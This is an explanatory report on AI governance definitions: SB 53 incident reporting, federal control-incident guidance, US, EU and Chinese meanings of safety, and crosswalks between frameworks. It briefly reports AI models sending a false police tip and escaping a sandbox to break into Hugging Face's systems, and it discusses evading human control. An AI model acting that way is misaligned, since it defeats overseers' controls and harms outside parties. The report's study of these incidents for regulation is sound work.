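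Another episode that Anthropic disclosed shows why it matters when a deadline starts. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so the two months before Anthropic detected the tip would not have counted toward it, even if the tip had been a critical safety incident.

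### OpenAI's missing loss-of-control assessments

SB 53 can also make loss of control a legal matter when no incident has occurred. On September 14, Nolan and Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which dates from May, commits the company to assessing each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and assigning it a risk tier in each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them.

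OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had published assessments of the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation of our approach". It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

This defense relies on mapping one framework to the other, which works better for some categories than for others. Astra's Critical rating for cyber attacks corresponds to Tier 3, so readers can work out the missing cyber tier. They couldn't do this for a model rated High, because Tier 2 is narrower than High. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so readers have no rating to translate for that risk.

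OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That might answer the charge that it ignored its own framework, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so the Midas Project can't take the question to court under those provisions.

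In February, the Midas Project made a separate complaint, also covered by Fortune (2026), about GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. The watchdog alleged that the model had reached OpenAI's High cyber threshold and that the company had released it without the specific safeguards against misalignment that its framework required.

### The federal definition

The US government began building its own reporting process in October 2026. After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency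 published guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. This guidance is voluntary, even though the task force had said that developers "must" disclose incidents.

In Hoefer's summary, the guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these undermine rules or safeguards that the operator relies on to keep the agent within its task or under human supervision. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. An adversary directing the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it read, doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The guidance also defines a "control near-miss", an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and sets up channels for sharing information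 about both with the three agencies.

The Hugging Face incident clearly fits this definition, since the models compromised the sandbox meant to contain them. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too. That seems right if an instruction to use a practice form counts as a control, though someone could argue that 20 incomplete forms are not "significant".

The federal definition and SB 53's overlap, but each covers incidents the other doesn't. The federal definition is broader in that it doesn't require harm. SB 53 covers some incidents that the federal definition excludes, such as when a thief steals a frontier model's weights and uses the model to injure someone, and the model does exactly what the thief asks. California requires a report, but this is not a control incident under the federal definition because the model took no uninstructed action.

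That could matter in California, where the Office of Emergency Services may accept federal rules, including guidance documents, in place of the state's own reporting. The control-incident definition alone would not be a safe substitute because it leaves out the stolen weights. Michael's process might fill that gap if it covers breaches and hacks as planned. If the office accepted a federal guidance document, a developer that chose to follow it and then failed to do so would violate SB 53, even if the guidance were voluntary everywhere else.

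## Safety and security in the United States, the European Union and China

In engineering, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from deliberate attacks. The Hugging Face incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, which hadn't meant its models to attack anyone, and a security breach for Hugging Face, which had intruders in its systems. Policy texts often don't distinguish between the two terms, and Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both.

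### Two ways to draw the line

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the terms by intent. An AI system is safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, and secure if it withstands intentional attacks. They use the example of a message altered on its way from Alice to Bob to show that the two problems need different tools. If noise on the line might change a letter, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that Bob notices the change. But an attacker who alters the message can calculate a new checksum to match, so to detect an attack Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

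*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety prevents a system from harming its surroundings, and security prevents the surroundings from harming the system. The two distinctions often but not always give the same result.

| Event | By intent | By direction of harm |
|---|---|---|
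| A self-driving car misreads a sign and hits someone | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security |
| A criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack | Security | Safety |
| A flood in a data center damages a model's files | Safety | Security |

The chatbot case matters most for AI frameworks, because most capability thresholds are about people misusing a model. The International AI Safety Report counts such misuse as a safety problem and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks. Lin and colleagues prefer a stricter separation. They say "AI safety" first referred to concern about future systems harming humanity, and its meaning broadened as some researchers added other dangers but kept the name.

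The distinction between safety and security helps engineers choose tools, but it's less useful to someone drafting a law. If an attacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, a security failure has caused a safety failure, and the law needs to prevent the crash either way. The EU's Code of Practice covers both in one chapter.

### Translating *anquan*

In Chinese AI policy, *anquan* can refer to extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models or the control of politically sensitive content. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) therefore uses "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

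CSET's translation of a Chinese national standard for chatbots and similar public services shows how translators choose between "safety" and "security". The English version is titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), and the standard comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The full Chinese title contains *anquan* twice. CSET translates the first as part of "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety", although the standard's own English title uses "security" for the second. CSET explains that the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. CSET still uses "security" where it fits better. It calls the section on what a model produces "Model Output Safety". Another section requires training systems to be kept apart from those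 that serve users, to prevent data leaks and improper access, and CSET calls it "Model Environment Security".

These are sensible choices, but they add a distinction that the Chinese word doesn't make. CSET's explanation also doesn't fit the whole standard. An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and output, starting with violations of "socialist core values" such as inciting people to subvert state power or undermining national unity. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. A chatbot's accurate summary of a separatist movement's arguments could therefore fail the standard without any accident or attack. None of the 31 entries mentions loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons.

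TC260, the committee that administers this standard, used "Safety" rather than "Security" in the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), for which it supplied the English text itself. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a bilingual second version that kept "Safety" in the title. A mapper who relied on official English titles could file the framework under safety and the standard under security.

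Translation can also change the emphasis. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name puts development before safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives both names.

Analysts disagree about how closely *anquan* now matches the Western meaning. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promises "AI safety and security". Some Western researchers took it as a sign of consensus on catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this, partly because ten of the signatories had helped draft the standard that lists the 31 risks, and so probably understood *anquan* in the sense used there, with political control first. Their role in drafting it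 is a reason for caution, but a company that helped write a censorship rule could still mean something else by *anquan* in a pledge.

Sheehan reads *anquan* differently in a Communist Party decision of July 2024, whose official English translation calls for oversight systems to ensure AI "safety". The clause appears in a passage on disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while a separate section covers AI-generated content. He infers that *anquan* here means protection from large-scale threats to the public. The clause's placement is better evidence than the overlap between drafters and signatories, because it comes from the text itself. The two readings don't conflict, since the word can have a different scope in a chatbot standard than in a party decision.

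### A study of the words around "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the United States, the European Union and China use the same vocabulary to govern different objects. In their view, the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as infrastructure to keep socially stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and conclude that technical adjustments alone can't align the three approaches.

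Their evidence is a comparison of official texts from 2023 to 2025. They name three of these, the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but give no full list. Their software joined phrases such as "high risk" into single terms and divided the Chinese text into words. It then moved a window 15 terms wide along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. The score for a pair of terms, x and y, is:

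NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means neither ever appears without the other. Guo and Zhang used these scores to build a network for each jurisdiction that links associated terms. They then compared which terms had the most links and which scored highest with "safety".

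| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Terms closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |
| Uses of "safety" or *anquan* | 154 | 26 | 196 |

The European result is the best supported. "Health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows, and the AI Act repeatedly lists health, safety and fundamental rights together as what it protects.

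Guo and Zhang's evidence that American policy treats safety as an engineering property is very weak. They base this conclusion on "robustness" and "reliability", each of which seems to occur only once in the American texts. A single use of a word normally falls in 15 successive windows, and each of these words appears in exactly 15.

The windows also seem to cover more text than intended. Guo and Zhang set each window at 15 terms to match the length of a complex policy clause. In the American documents, "safety" appears in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15 and both in 14. Those counts give the published score of 0.383 only if there were about 2,000 windows in total, and the executive order alone has many times that number of words. The software must have discarded most words before counting, so the 15 remaining terms in a window could come from several different sentences.

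Translation also affects the comparison. The English networks have separate entries for "safety" and "security", and the two are close neighbors in the EU's network. The Chinese network has one entry, *anquan*, for both meanings, so their closeness can't be measured there. Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" that bridges technical and political terms, but it links to 14 of the 49 other terms in its network, the same number as "safety" in each of the English networks. On the study's measure of how often a term lies on the shortest path between others, *anquan* scores 0.05, far below "algorithm" at 0.29.

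Some of the differences may also come from the type of document. The three named texts are a law, a presidential order and a diplomatic initiative, which would probably use different words even if one government had written them all. Comparing several texts from each jurisdiction would show whether the differences between jurisdictions are larger than those within them.

The study therefore gives some support to the claim that official texts discuss safety alongside different concerns. It doesn't show that the governments regulate different things. The words near "safety" indicate what a text is about, but a mapper needs the definitions of the term to find out which cases fall under both.

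Different meanings would not necessarily prevent cooperation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange information about threats and testing methods. For example, they could compare ways of testing whether a model can evade human control, without agreeing on everything else that *anquan* covers.

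### When vagueness is useful

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that lets each party sign the same text while understanding it differently. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, on the risks of the most advanced AI, shows why such wording can be useful, whether or not its drafters were vague on purpose. China, the United States and the EU all signed it. Sheehan points out that it placed no new requirements on them and that China had other reasons to sign, such as keeping its place in international discussions. A precise definition of safety might have discouraged some parties from signing, and a declaration with no new requirements had little need for one.

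In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel but used different names for its subject. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", while China's State Council confirmed one for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so it would be a false match for researchers' term "superintelligence", which means AI far more capable than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, kept "artificial intelligence".

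### When it lets speakers claim too much

Ambiguity can also let someone make an impressive claim and defend only a modest one. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call this "glosslighting". A speaker uses a familiar word that has a narrow technical definition, the audience takes it in the familiar sense, and the speaker cites the technical definition if anyone objects. One of their examples is "alignment". To the public it suggests that an AI system shares human values, but in technical work it often means that the system does well on a much narrower substitute, such as a model of which answers people prefer.

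LaCroix and colleagues accept that deliberate ambiguity can be useful, such as when people with a shared background explore a new topic. They consider it harmful when it systematically misleads some audiences while letting speakers deny that they meant the misleading sense. The speaker doesn't have to intend this, because the more exciting reading can attract funding and publicity.

The pattern they describe is easy to recognize, but they support it mainly with examples of terms and headlines, which can't show how many people were misled. The charge is also hard to refute because it leaves out intent, and almost any technical term borrowed from ordinary language will mislead somebody. "Safety" can mislead in the same way. If a company truthfully announces that its chatbot has passed a safety test, but the test was for offensive language, customers may still assume that the chatbot can't help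 anyone build a weapon.

### When something depends on the word

Vague terms such as "red teaming" and "catastrophic risk" cause little harm until a duty, a test or a penalty depends on them. SB 53 therefore has to define "catastrophic risk" in numbers, while Anthropic's voluntary policy can rely on the term's plain meaning.

The US–China channel is somewhere in between. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each country should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But as of November 17, 2026, public statements had not made clear what would trigger a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

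If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and broke into an American company's servers, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, American officials would expect a warning. But a Chinese official who relied on the list of 31 risks would find no entry that clearly describes the event. If no warning came, American officials couldn't tell whether their Chinese counterparts had hidden the incident or just classified it differently. A chatbot that spread false rumors of a bank failure would easily fit under "false and harmful information" on the Chinese list, but American officials might not expect a warning about it.

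Agreeing on a translation of *anquan* wouldn't solve this and may not be necessary. The Chinese standard uses the ambiguous word throughout but separately requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled output contain none of the 31 risks. Assessors may disagree about individual answers, but a company faces the same test whether an English translator writes "safety" or "security". The United States and China could likewise keep two names for their channel if they agreed on a list of events that require a warning.

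## Published crosswalks between AI frameworks

A company or government that wants to compare two AI frameworks can often download a table that matches their items. Some tables list only clause numbers and others give full definitions side by side, but many leave readers to work out how the matched items relate.

### NIST's collection

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* web page lists 13 crosswalks involving the agency's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) or its generative AI profile. NIST made three of them, and outside organizations supplied the other ten.

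| Paired with the AI RMF | Supplied by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation on AI, proposed EU AI Act and two US government documents | NIST | January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894, final draft (superseded) | NIST | January 2023 |
| BSA's Framework to Build Trust in AI | BSA, a software industry group | April 2023 |
| Singapore's AI Verify | NIST | October 2023 |
| A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for AI | University of California, Berkeley | December 2023 |
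| ISO 5338 and 5339 | INCITS, a US standards body | April 2024 |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business: terminology | Japan's AI Safety Institute | April 2024 |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business: concepts | Japan's AI Safety Institute | September 2024 |
| Korea's Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI | TTA, a Korean standards body | December 2024 |
| AI Verify again, paired with the generative AI profile | Singapore's IMDA, a regulator | May 2025 |
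| ISO/IEC 23894, revised crosswalk | INCITS | August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | INCITS | August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft | – |

None of these crosswalks covers SB 53, the Code of Practice or a company safety framework. The EU AI Act appears only in its proposed form, from more than a year before it became law.

NIST staff review each submission before posting it. A crosswalk must reflect the contents of the AI RMF accurately, but NIST's conditions include no such requirement for the other document. A crosswalk also must not advertise a product. The other document must be free to use online, although the list includes many ISO standards, which ISO normally charges for.

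### Lists of clause numbers

The AI RMF has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which divide into categories and then subcategories. Microsoft's table, which NIST hosts, pairs each subcategory with clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how an organization manages its AI processes. The table lists the clauses' numbers and titles without showing how they relate to the subcategory.

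Some pairs are hard to interpret. The subcategory on evaluating security and resilience has seven ISO clauses beside it, with titles such as "AI roles and responsibilities" and "Objectives for responsible use of AI system". None of the titles mentions security, and judging by them, a company could follow all seven clauses without testing whether an attacker could get into its system.

The table also contains errors. Clause B.2.2 is titled "AI policy" in several rows but "Customers" in another, and elsewhere "Customers" belongs to B.10.4. A reader can't tell whether the number or the title is wrong in that row. Microsoft also worked from the final draft of the standard, so anyone using the table should check the clauses against the published version.

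NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* is a simpler table. It pairs the AI RMF's 19 categories with clauses from a draft of ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, and puts a dash beside eight categories, including all four in Manage. The dashes in Manage matter because a company that only assesses impacts hasn't yet done anything about them. But it's unclear from the table whether a dash means that the standard has nothing on the subject or just nothing worth listing.

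The revised table for ISO/IEC 23894, also on NIST's site, matches clauses only to the AI RMF's four functions. Unlike the other two tables, it lists an ISO clause, 6.2 ("Communication and consultation"), as having no counterpart in the AI RMF. This is debatable, because the AI RMF has a category on engaging with "relevant AI actors", and the same table pairs clause 5.4.5, on establishing communication and consultation, with Govern. But recording the non-match at least lets readers dispute it.

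### Three rows with the same word on both sides

NIST's *Crosswalk 1* compares the terminology of the AI RMF and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, and gives both definitions in full. It notes that the Japanese guidelines don't define validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, and don't clearly mention resilience, and it lists four terms that only the Japanese guidelines define, such as "human-centric". These details make it much easier to check than the ISO tables. However, it doesn't record how the definitions relate when both documents define a term, so the verdicts below come from comparing the definitions.

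| Term | NIST AI RMF | Japan's guidelines | Relation of NIST's term to Japan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances | The same, and it avoids significantly incorrect decisions about unrelated events | Broader |
| Safety | Under defined conditions, the system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment | Businesses should not harm the lives, bodies or property of people involved with AI | Overlapping |
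| Accuracy | Results are close to the true or accepted values | "The AI works satisfactorily for the requirements" | Overlapping |

The Japanese definition of robustness adds a condition to NIST's, so every system that meets it also meets NIST's, but not the reverse. Suppose a system that looks for fractures in X-rays works equally well on sharp and blurry images, but reports a fracture when given a photograph of a dog. It is robust under NIST's definition but probably not under Japan's. One could argue that a dog photograph is just another circumstance, which would make the definitions nearly equivalent.

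NIST's and Japan's definitions of safety each cover failures that the other doesn't. A delivery robot that runs a red light and narrowly misses a cyclist has endangered a life without harming anyone, so it fails only NIST's definition. If the robot's maker specifies that it should run only on dry pavement, and it slides on ice and breaks a pedestrian's leg, the accident falls outside NIST's "defined conditions", but Japan's wording has no such exception. NIST's definition also describes a system, while Japan's describes how a business should behave.

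The "accuracy" row is the most likely to mislead a mapper who looks only at the word. NIST uses the term to mean closeness to a true value. Japan's "accuracy" is closer to NIST's "validation", which means confirming that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. A program that estimates house prices to within 1% is accurate in NIST's sense, but it doesn't work satisfactorily if it takes an hour and its users need an answer in a second. A chatbot that writes birthday poems can meet every requirement, although a poem has no true value to be close to. The crosswalk matches terms by name, so it has no Japanese definition beside "validation".

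### Rows that record more than a pair

Biomedical researchers have had similar trouble with two-column tables. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022) describes a table format designed to prevent it. Version 0.9 requires each mapping to include the two terms, the relation between them and the method used to match them. Optional fields include the author, a reviewer, the date, the versions of both sources and a confidence score. A mapper can also record that they considered a pair and rejected it, which would remove the doubt about what a dash means.

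Their example of what can go wrong comes from an online service that stored plain cross-references between medical vocabularies. A user who looked up "free limb" in one vocabulary got "limb" in a second, and could follow another link to "extremities" in a third. But "extremities" usually means hands or feet, not whole limbs. This chained mapping, made by joining one mapping to another, failed because the service didn't distinguish exact matches from terms that were only related.

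IBM uses SSSOM for AI risks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalog of risks and Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that links the catalog to others. The original Atlas groups risks by whether they arise in a model's input, inference or output, or outside the technology. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls the project "among the most operationally serious" of the published frameworks, but argues that this grouping complicates compliance crosswalks because regulators organize risks by kind of harm.

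The Atlas page for "hallucination" shows why the relation matters. It lists two related risks under the same heading: NIST's "confabulation" and "overreliance" from OWASP, the software security organization. Confabulation is another name for much the same fault in a model. Overreliance means that users trust a model too much, which they can do even when the model is usually right. A developer who reduced hallucinations would also reduce confabulation, but might make overreliance worse, because people tend to check a reliable system less often.

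The table below compares a row from Microsoft's crosswalk with a sample row from IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, a guide for contributors. The last column is an invented example of a fuller row, using the robustness definitions.

| Field | Microsoft's row | IBM's sample row | Fuller row (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | Govern 1.7, on decommissioning AI systems | Violent crimes | Robustness, NIST AI RMF 1.0 |
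| Second term | B.6.2.6, "AI system operation and monitoring" | Harmful output | Robustness, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business |
| Relation | – | Related | The second term is narrower |
| Method | – | Manual | Manual comparison of definitions |
| Author | – | An email address | A named expert |
| Date | – | March 31, 2025 | December 1, 2026 |
| Confidence | – | – | 0.8 |

A reader of Microsoft's row can only look up the clause and guess why it is there. The fuller row shows that meeting Japan's definition is enough to meet NIST's, and that the mapper had some doubt. It also lists a person to ask and a date to compare with later versions of either document.

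Despite its extra columns, IBM's sample row is hardly more informative about the relation than Microsoft's, because "related" in SSSOM means only that two terms are associated in some unspecified way. IBM's software can also propose mappings automatically, by comparing numerical representations of the risks' descriptions or by asking a language model. IBM calls human verification of the results "essential".

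Some crosswalks of the AI RMF record precise relations. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the AI RMF to a catalog of security and privacy controls, using the NIST relations from Scarfone and colleagues' guide. Its rows for Govern 1 include one control that covers the whole category and two that only intersect with it. Unlike Microsoft's table, the mapping therefore shows users which control to start with.

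### The Dublin mapping of the AI Act's data rules

*Mapping Data Governance Requirements* (Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis, 2024) compares Article 10 of the EU AI Act with ISO/IEC 5259, a series of standards on data quality for machine learning. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. The comparison could matter in law because ISO/IEC 5259 was a candidate to become a "harmonised" European standard. Under the Act, a high-risk system that meets such a standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers.

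The researchers, based in Dublin, split the legal text and the standard into individual requirements. For each one, they recorded who has to act and whether the text requires, recommends or permits the action. They linked requirements that "completely" or "partially" satisfy one another, and noted where definitions or costs differ and where one text uses "shall" and the other "should". A provider could learn much more from these details than from a list of clause numbers. For example, one row records that the Act and the standard define transparency differently.

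The results are much less reliable than the method. The paper defines "completely satisfies" to mean that a requirement in the standard satisfies one in the Act, which is the direction a company needs. But it reports that transparency under the Act completely satisfies the standard's requirement for data quality management, which is the opposite direction. A table in the paper describes the match between the two as only partial.

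The labels for broader and narrower terms, which come from SKOS, a standard vocabulary for linking concepts, have a similar problem. In SKOS, a "broad match" means that the second term is broader, and a "narrow match" means that it is narrower. The paper labels the link from "high-risk AI system" to "AI application" a narrow match, although its explanation describes AI applications as the broader concept. Software using this label would classify every AI application as a high-risk AI system. The paper also labels the link from "provider" to "AI application" a narrow match, but a provider is a company or person, so neither term can include the other.

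The paper doesn't identify any requirement of Article 10 that has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 5259, so a company that followed the standard couldn't learn from the paper what it still had to do. Several of the matches in its tables concern subjects that the Act covers mainly in other articles, such as human oversight. A formal evaluation, which Aiyankovil and colleagues left for later, would probably have caught some of these errors.

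### METR's merged framework

An alternative to pairing two documents is to write a single text meant to satisfy both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy for an imaginary AI developer. The August version drew mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, and the November version added material from SB 53. The November version also has a key that marks which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which come from SB 53, and which come directly from none of these, such as example methods and best practices.

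These marks let a lawyer trace a sentence to its source, but they don't show whether a passage from one source would also meet the other's requirements. For instance, the wording for "loss of control" follows the Code, so a developer would still have to check whether it covers everything that counts under SB 53 as a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

The merged text also has to name the risks that the company promises to manage. The Code requires management of "systemic" risk, while SB 53 requires a framework for "catastrophic" risk. METR's introductory note describes a developer concerned with catastrophic risks, but the policy itself commits the developer to managing systemic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks of large-scale harm to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security, or to society as a whole.

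This is the safer choice for a company that wants to satisfy both documents. If the policy covered only catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, it would omit a model that manipulated millions of voters without killing anyone or damaging property, and the Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. METR's definition of systemic risk probably covers an incident that killed 60 people, although it gives no number for "large-scale". But the company would be promising more than California requires, and if it published the text as its SB 53 framework, it might face penalties there for breaking promises it made to satisfy the Code.

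METR warns that the example may not fully comply with its sources. It also doesn't believe the example is "state-of-the-art", which the Code requires a signatory's framework to be. In METR's view, then, a company that copied the text unchanged would fall short of the Code even if every passage matched its source.

### When a mapping has legal force

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule in place of the state's own incident reporting, so a finding that two rules match can change what a developer has to do. The office would do this by adopting regulations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

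The federal document must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's rule and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. It doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that wants to use this option must declare its intention to the Office of Emergency Services, and then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones.

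The condition about intention goes beyond an ordinary crosswalk, which compares what documents cover. A general federal rule on reporting data breaches might cover some of the same incidents as SB 53, but it probably wouldn't qualify, because its purpose is to protect personal data. The option applies only to incident reporting, so a large developer that used it would still have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework.

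California doesn't appear to have designated any federal document. There was little to designate until October 2026, when three federal agencies published guidance on control incidents. If the state considers that guidance, it will have to decide whether two overlapping definitions are "substantially equivalent", and the statute gives no measure for "substantially".

### Are crosswalks only aids to navigation?

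People who publish crosswalks can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that the tables only help readers find relevant passages. On this view, a pair in Microsoft's table shows readers where to look, and a reader who treats the paired items as equivalent has misused it.

NIST's statements support this defense. Its list says that including a crosswalk doesn't imply "that either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other". NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, the second Japanese table, says its purpose is to "compare and contrast" key concepts. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend bare pairs for pointing readers to more information, or when a mapper has few resources. But they advise mappers to document the intended use, because readers have no other clue to what a pair means. The ISO/IEC 42005 table has no such statement, and the disclaimer is on NIST's web page, not in the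 file, so somebody who received the file from a colleague would see only the pairs.

The defense is much weaker for products that turn pairs into compliance scores. The Art of Service tells customers they can use its *Cross-Framework Mapping* to "see exactly how" the controls in Japan's guidelines map to the AI RMF. The product gives a coverage percentage and two different counts of gaps for each pair of frameworks.

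| Source and target | Controls in the source | "Controls mapped" | Source controls with a direct match | Coverage | "Gaps found" | "Compliance gaps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's guidelines to AI RMF | 43 | 23 | 10 | 23% | 20 | 33 |
| AI RMF to Japan's guidelines | 52 | 23 | 11 | 21% | 29 | 41 |
| Japan's guidelines to ISO/IEC 23894 | 13 | 18 | 6 | 46% | 0 | 7 |

The coverage figures are the share of source controls with a direct match, such as 10 out of 43, and the "compliance gaps" are the remaining controls. The "gaps found" seem to be miscalculated. In the first two rows, they equal the number of source controls minus the number of "controls mapped", which appears to count pairs. One control can belong to several pairs, so this subtraction gives too few gaps. In the last row, there are more pairs than controls, and the result is zero. The Art of Service, which offers to build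 a version "you can hand to an assessor", therefore reports both zero "gaps found" and seven "compliance gaps" on its page for that mapping.

The percentages also depend on how someone divides a document into controls. Japan's guidelines are listed with 43 controls on one page and 13 on another. Coverage doesn't measure whether a match is exact, so two terms could count as fully covered even if their meanings differ as much as the two definitions of accuracy.

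The Art of Service describes its mappings as "AI-assisted interpretations" and says in a disclaimer that it doesn't provide legal or compliance advice. But on the same page, it says companies must create additional controls, policies or documentation wherever NIST's generative AI profile has no equivalent in the EU Taxonomy Regulation. That regulation defines which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable, so there is no reason for it to cover most of the risks in NIST's profile. Many of these "gaps" exist only because the two documents cover different subjects, and a company wouldn't need to address them to comply with either.

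## The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in American medicine

When an American patient sees a doctor, somebody translates the diagnosis into a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and puts it on the bill. Insurers use the code to decide what to pay and whether a treatment was medically necessary. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* (Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues, 2018) lists other uses, such as tracking how common diseases are, how many people die of them and the quality of care. A change in the codes affects insurers' decisions and all these other uses.

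On October 1, 2015, the United States replaced ICD-9-CM, which it had used since 1979, with ICD-10-CM. The old version had fallen behind medical practice. A surgeon couldn't use it to record whether an operation was on the left or right side of the body (Mainor, Morden and colleagues, 2018, *ICD-10 Coding Will Challenge Researchers*). It also didn't clearly separate care for a new fracture from follow-up care for an old one. The number of diagnosis codes rose from 14,025 to 69,823. Boyd (2015), in *The Effect of ICD-10-CM Coding on Nonmalignant Hematology*, says the extra detail was also meant to help insurers detect fraud and hospitals plan staffing and stocks of medicine. The government postponed the change twice from an original date in 2013 (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019, *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*).

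### Two one-way files

Hospitals, insurers and researchers had decades of records in the old codes and needed to compare them with records in the new ones. Two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, published the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) to help them.

The GEMs for diagnoses consist of two files. The forward file lists plausible ICD-10-CM translations for every ICD-9-CM code, and the backward file lists plausible ICD-9-CM translations for every ICD-10-CM code. Reversing one file does not produce the other. Caskey and colleagues report that only 24% of ICD-10-CM codes appear as translations in the forward file, while 70% of ICD-9-CM codes appear as translations in the backward file.

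*Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), the user's guide from the National Center for Health Statistics, explains three flags that can accompany a translation.

| Flag | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | The translation is not equivalent | The old code for microscopic blood in the urine has three possible new codes |
| No map | The target has no counterpart | The new codes for taking too little of an antidepressant have no old equivalent |
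| Combination | It takes several target codes together to express the source code | The new code for severe sepsis with septic shock needs two old codes, one for the sepsis and one for the shock |

The approximate flag is on for most entries, sometimes even when the old and new codes have the same description. This often happens with codes that have "other" in their descriptions, because their meaning depends on the codes around them. ICD-9-CM has a code for yeast infections of "other urogenital sites", and ICD-10-CM has a similar one for "other urogenital candidiasis". The ICD-10-CM code covers less, because yeast infections of the bladder and of the head of the penis have their own codes in that version. A mapper who compared only the two descriptions would record a false match. The flag shows that the codes differ, but not which one is broader.

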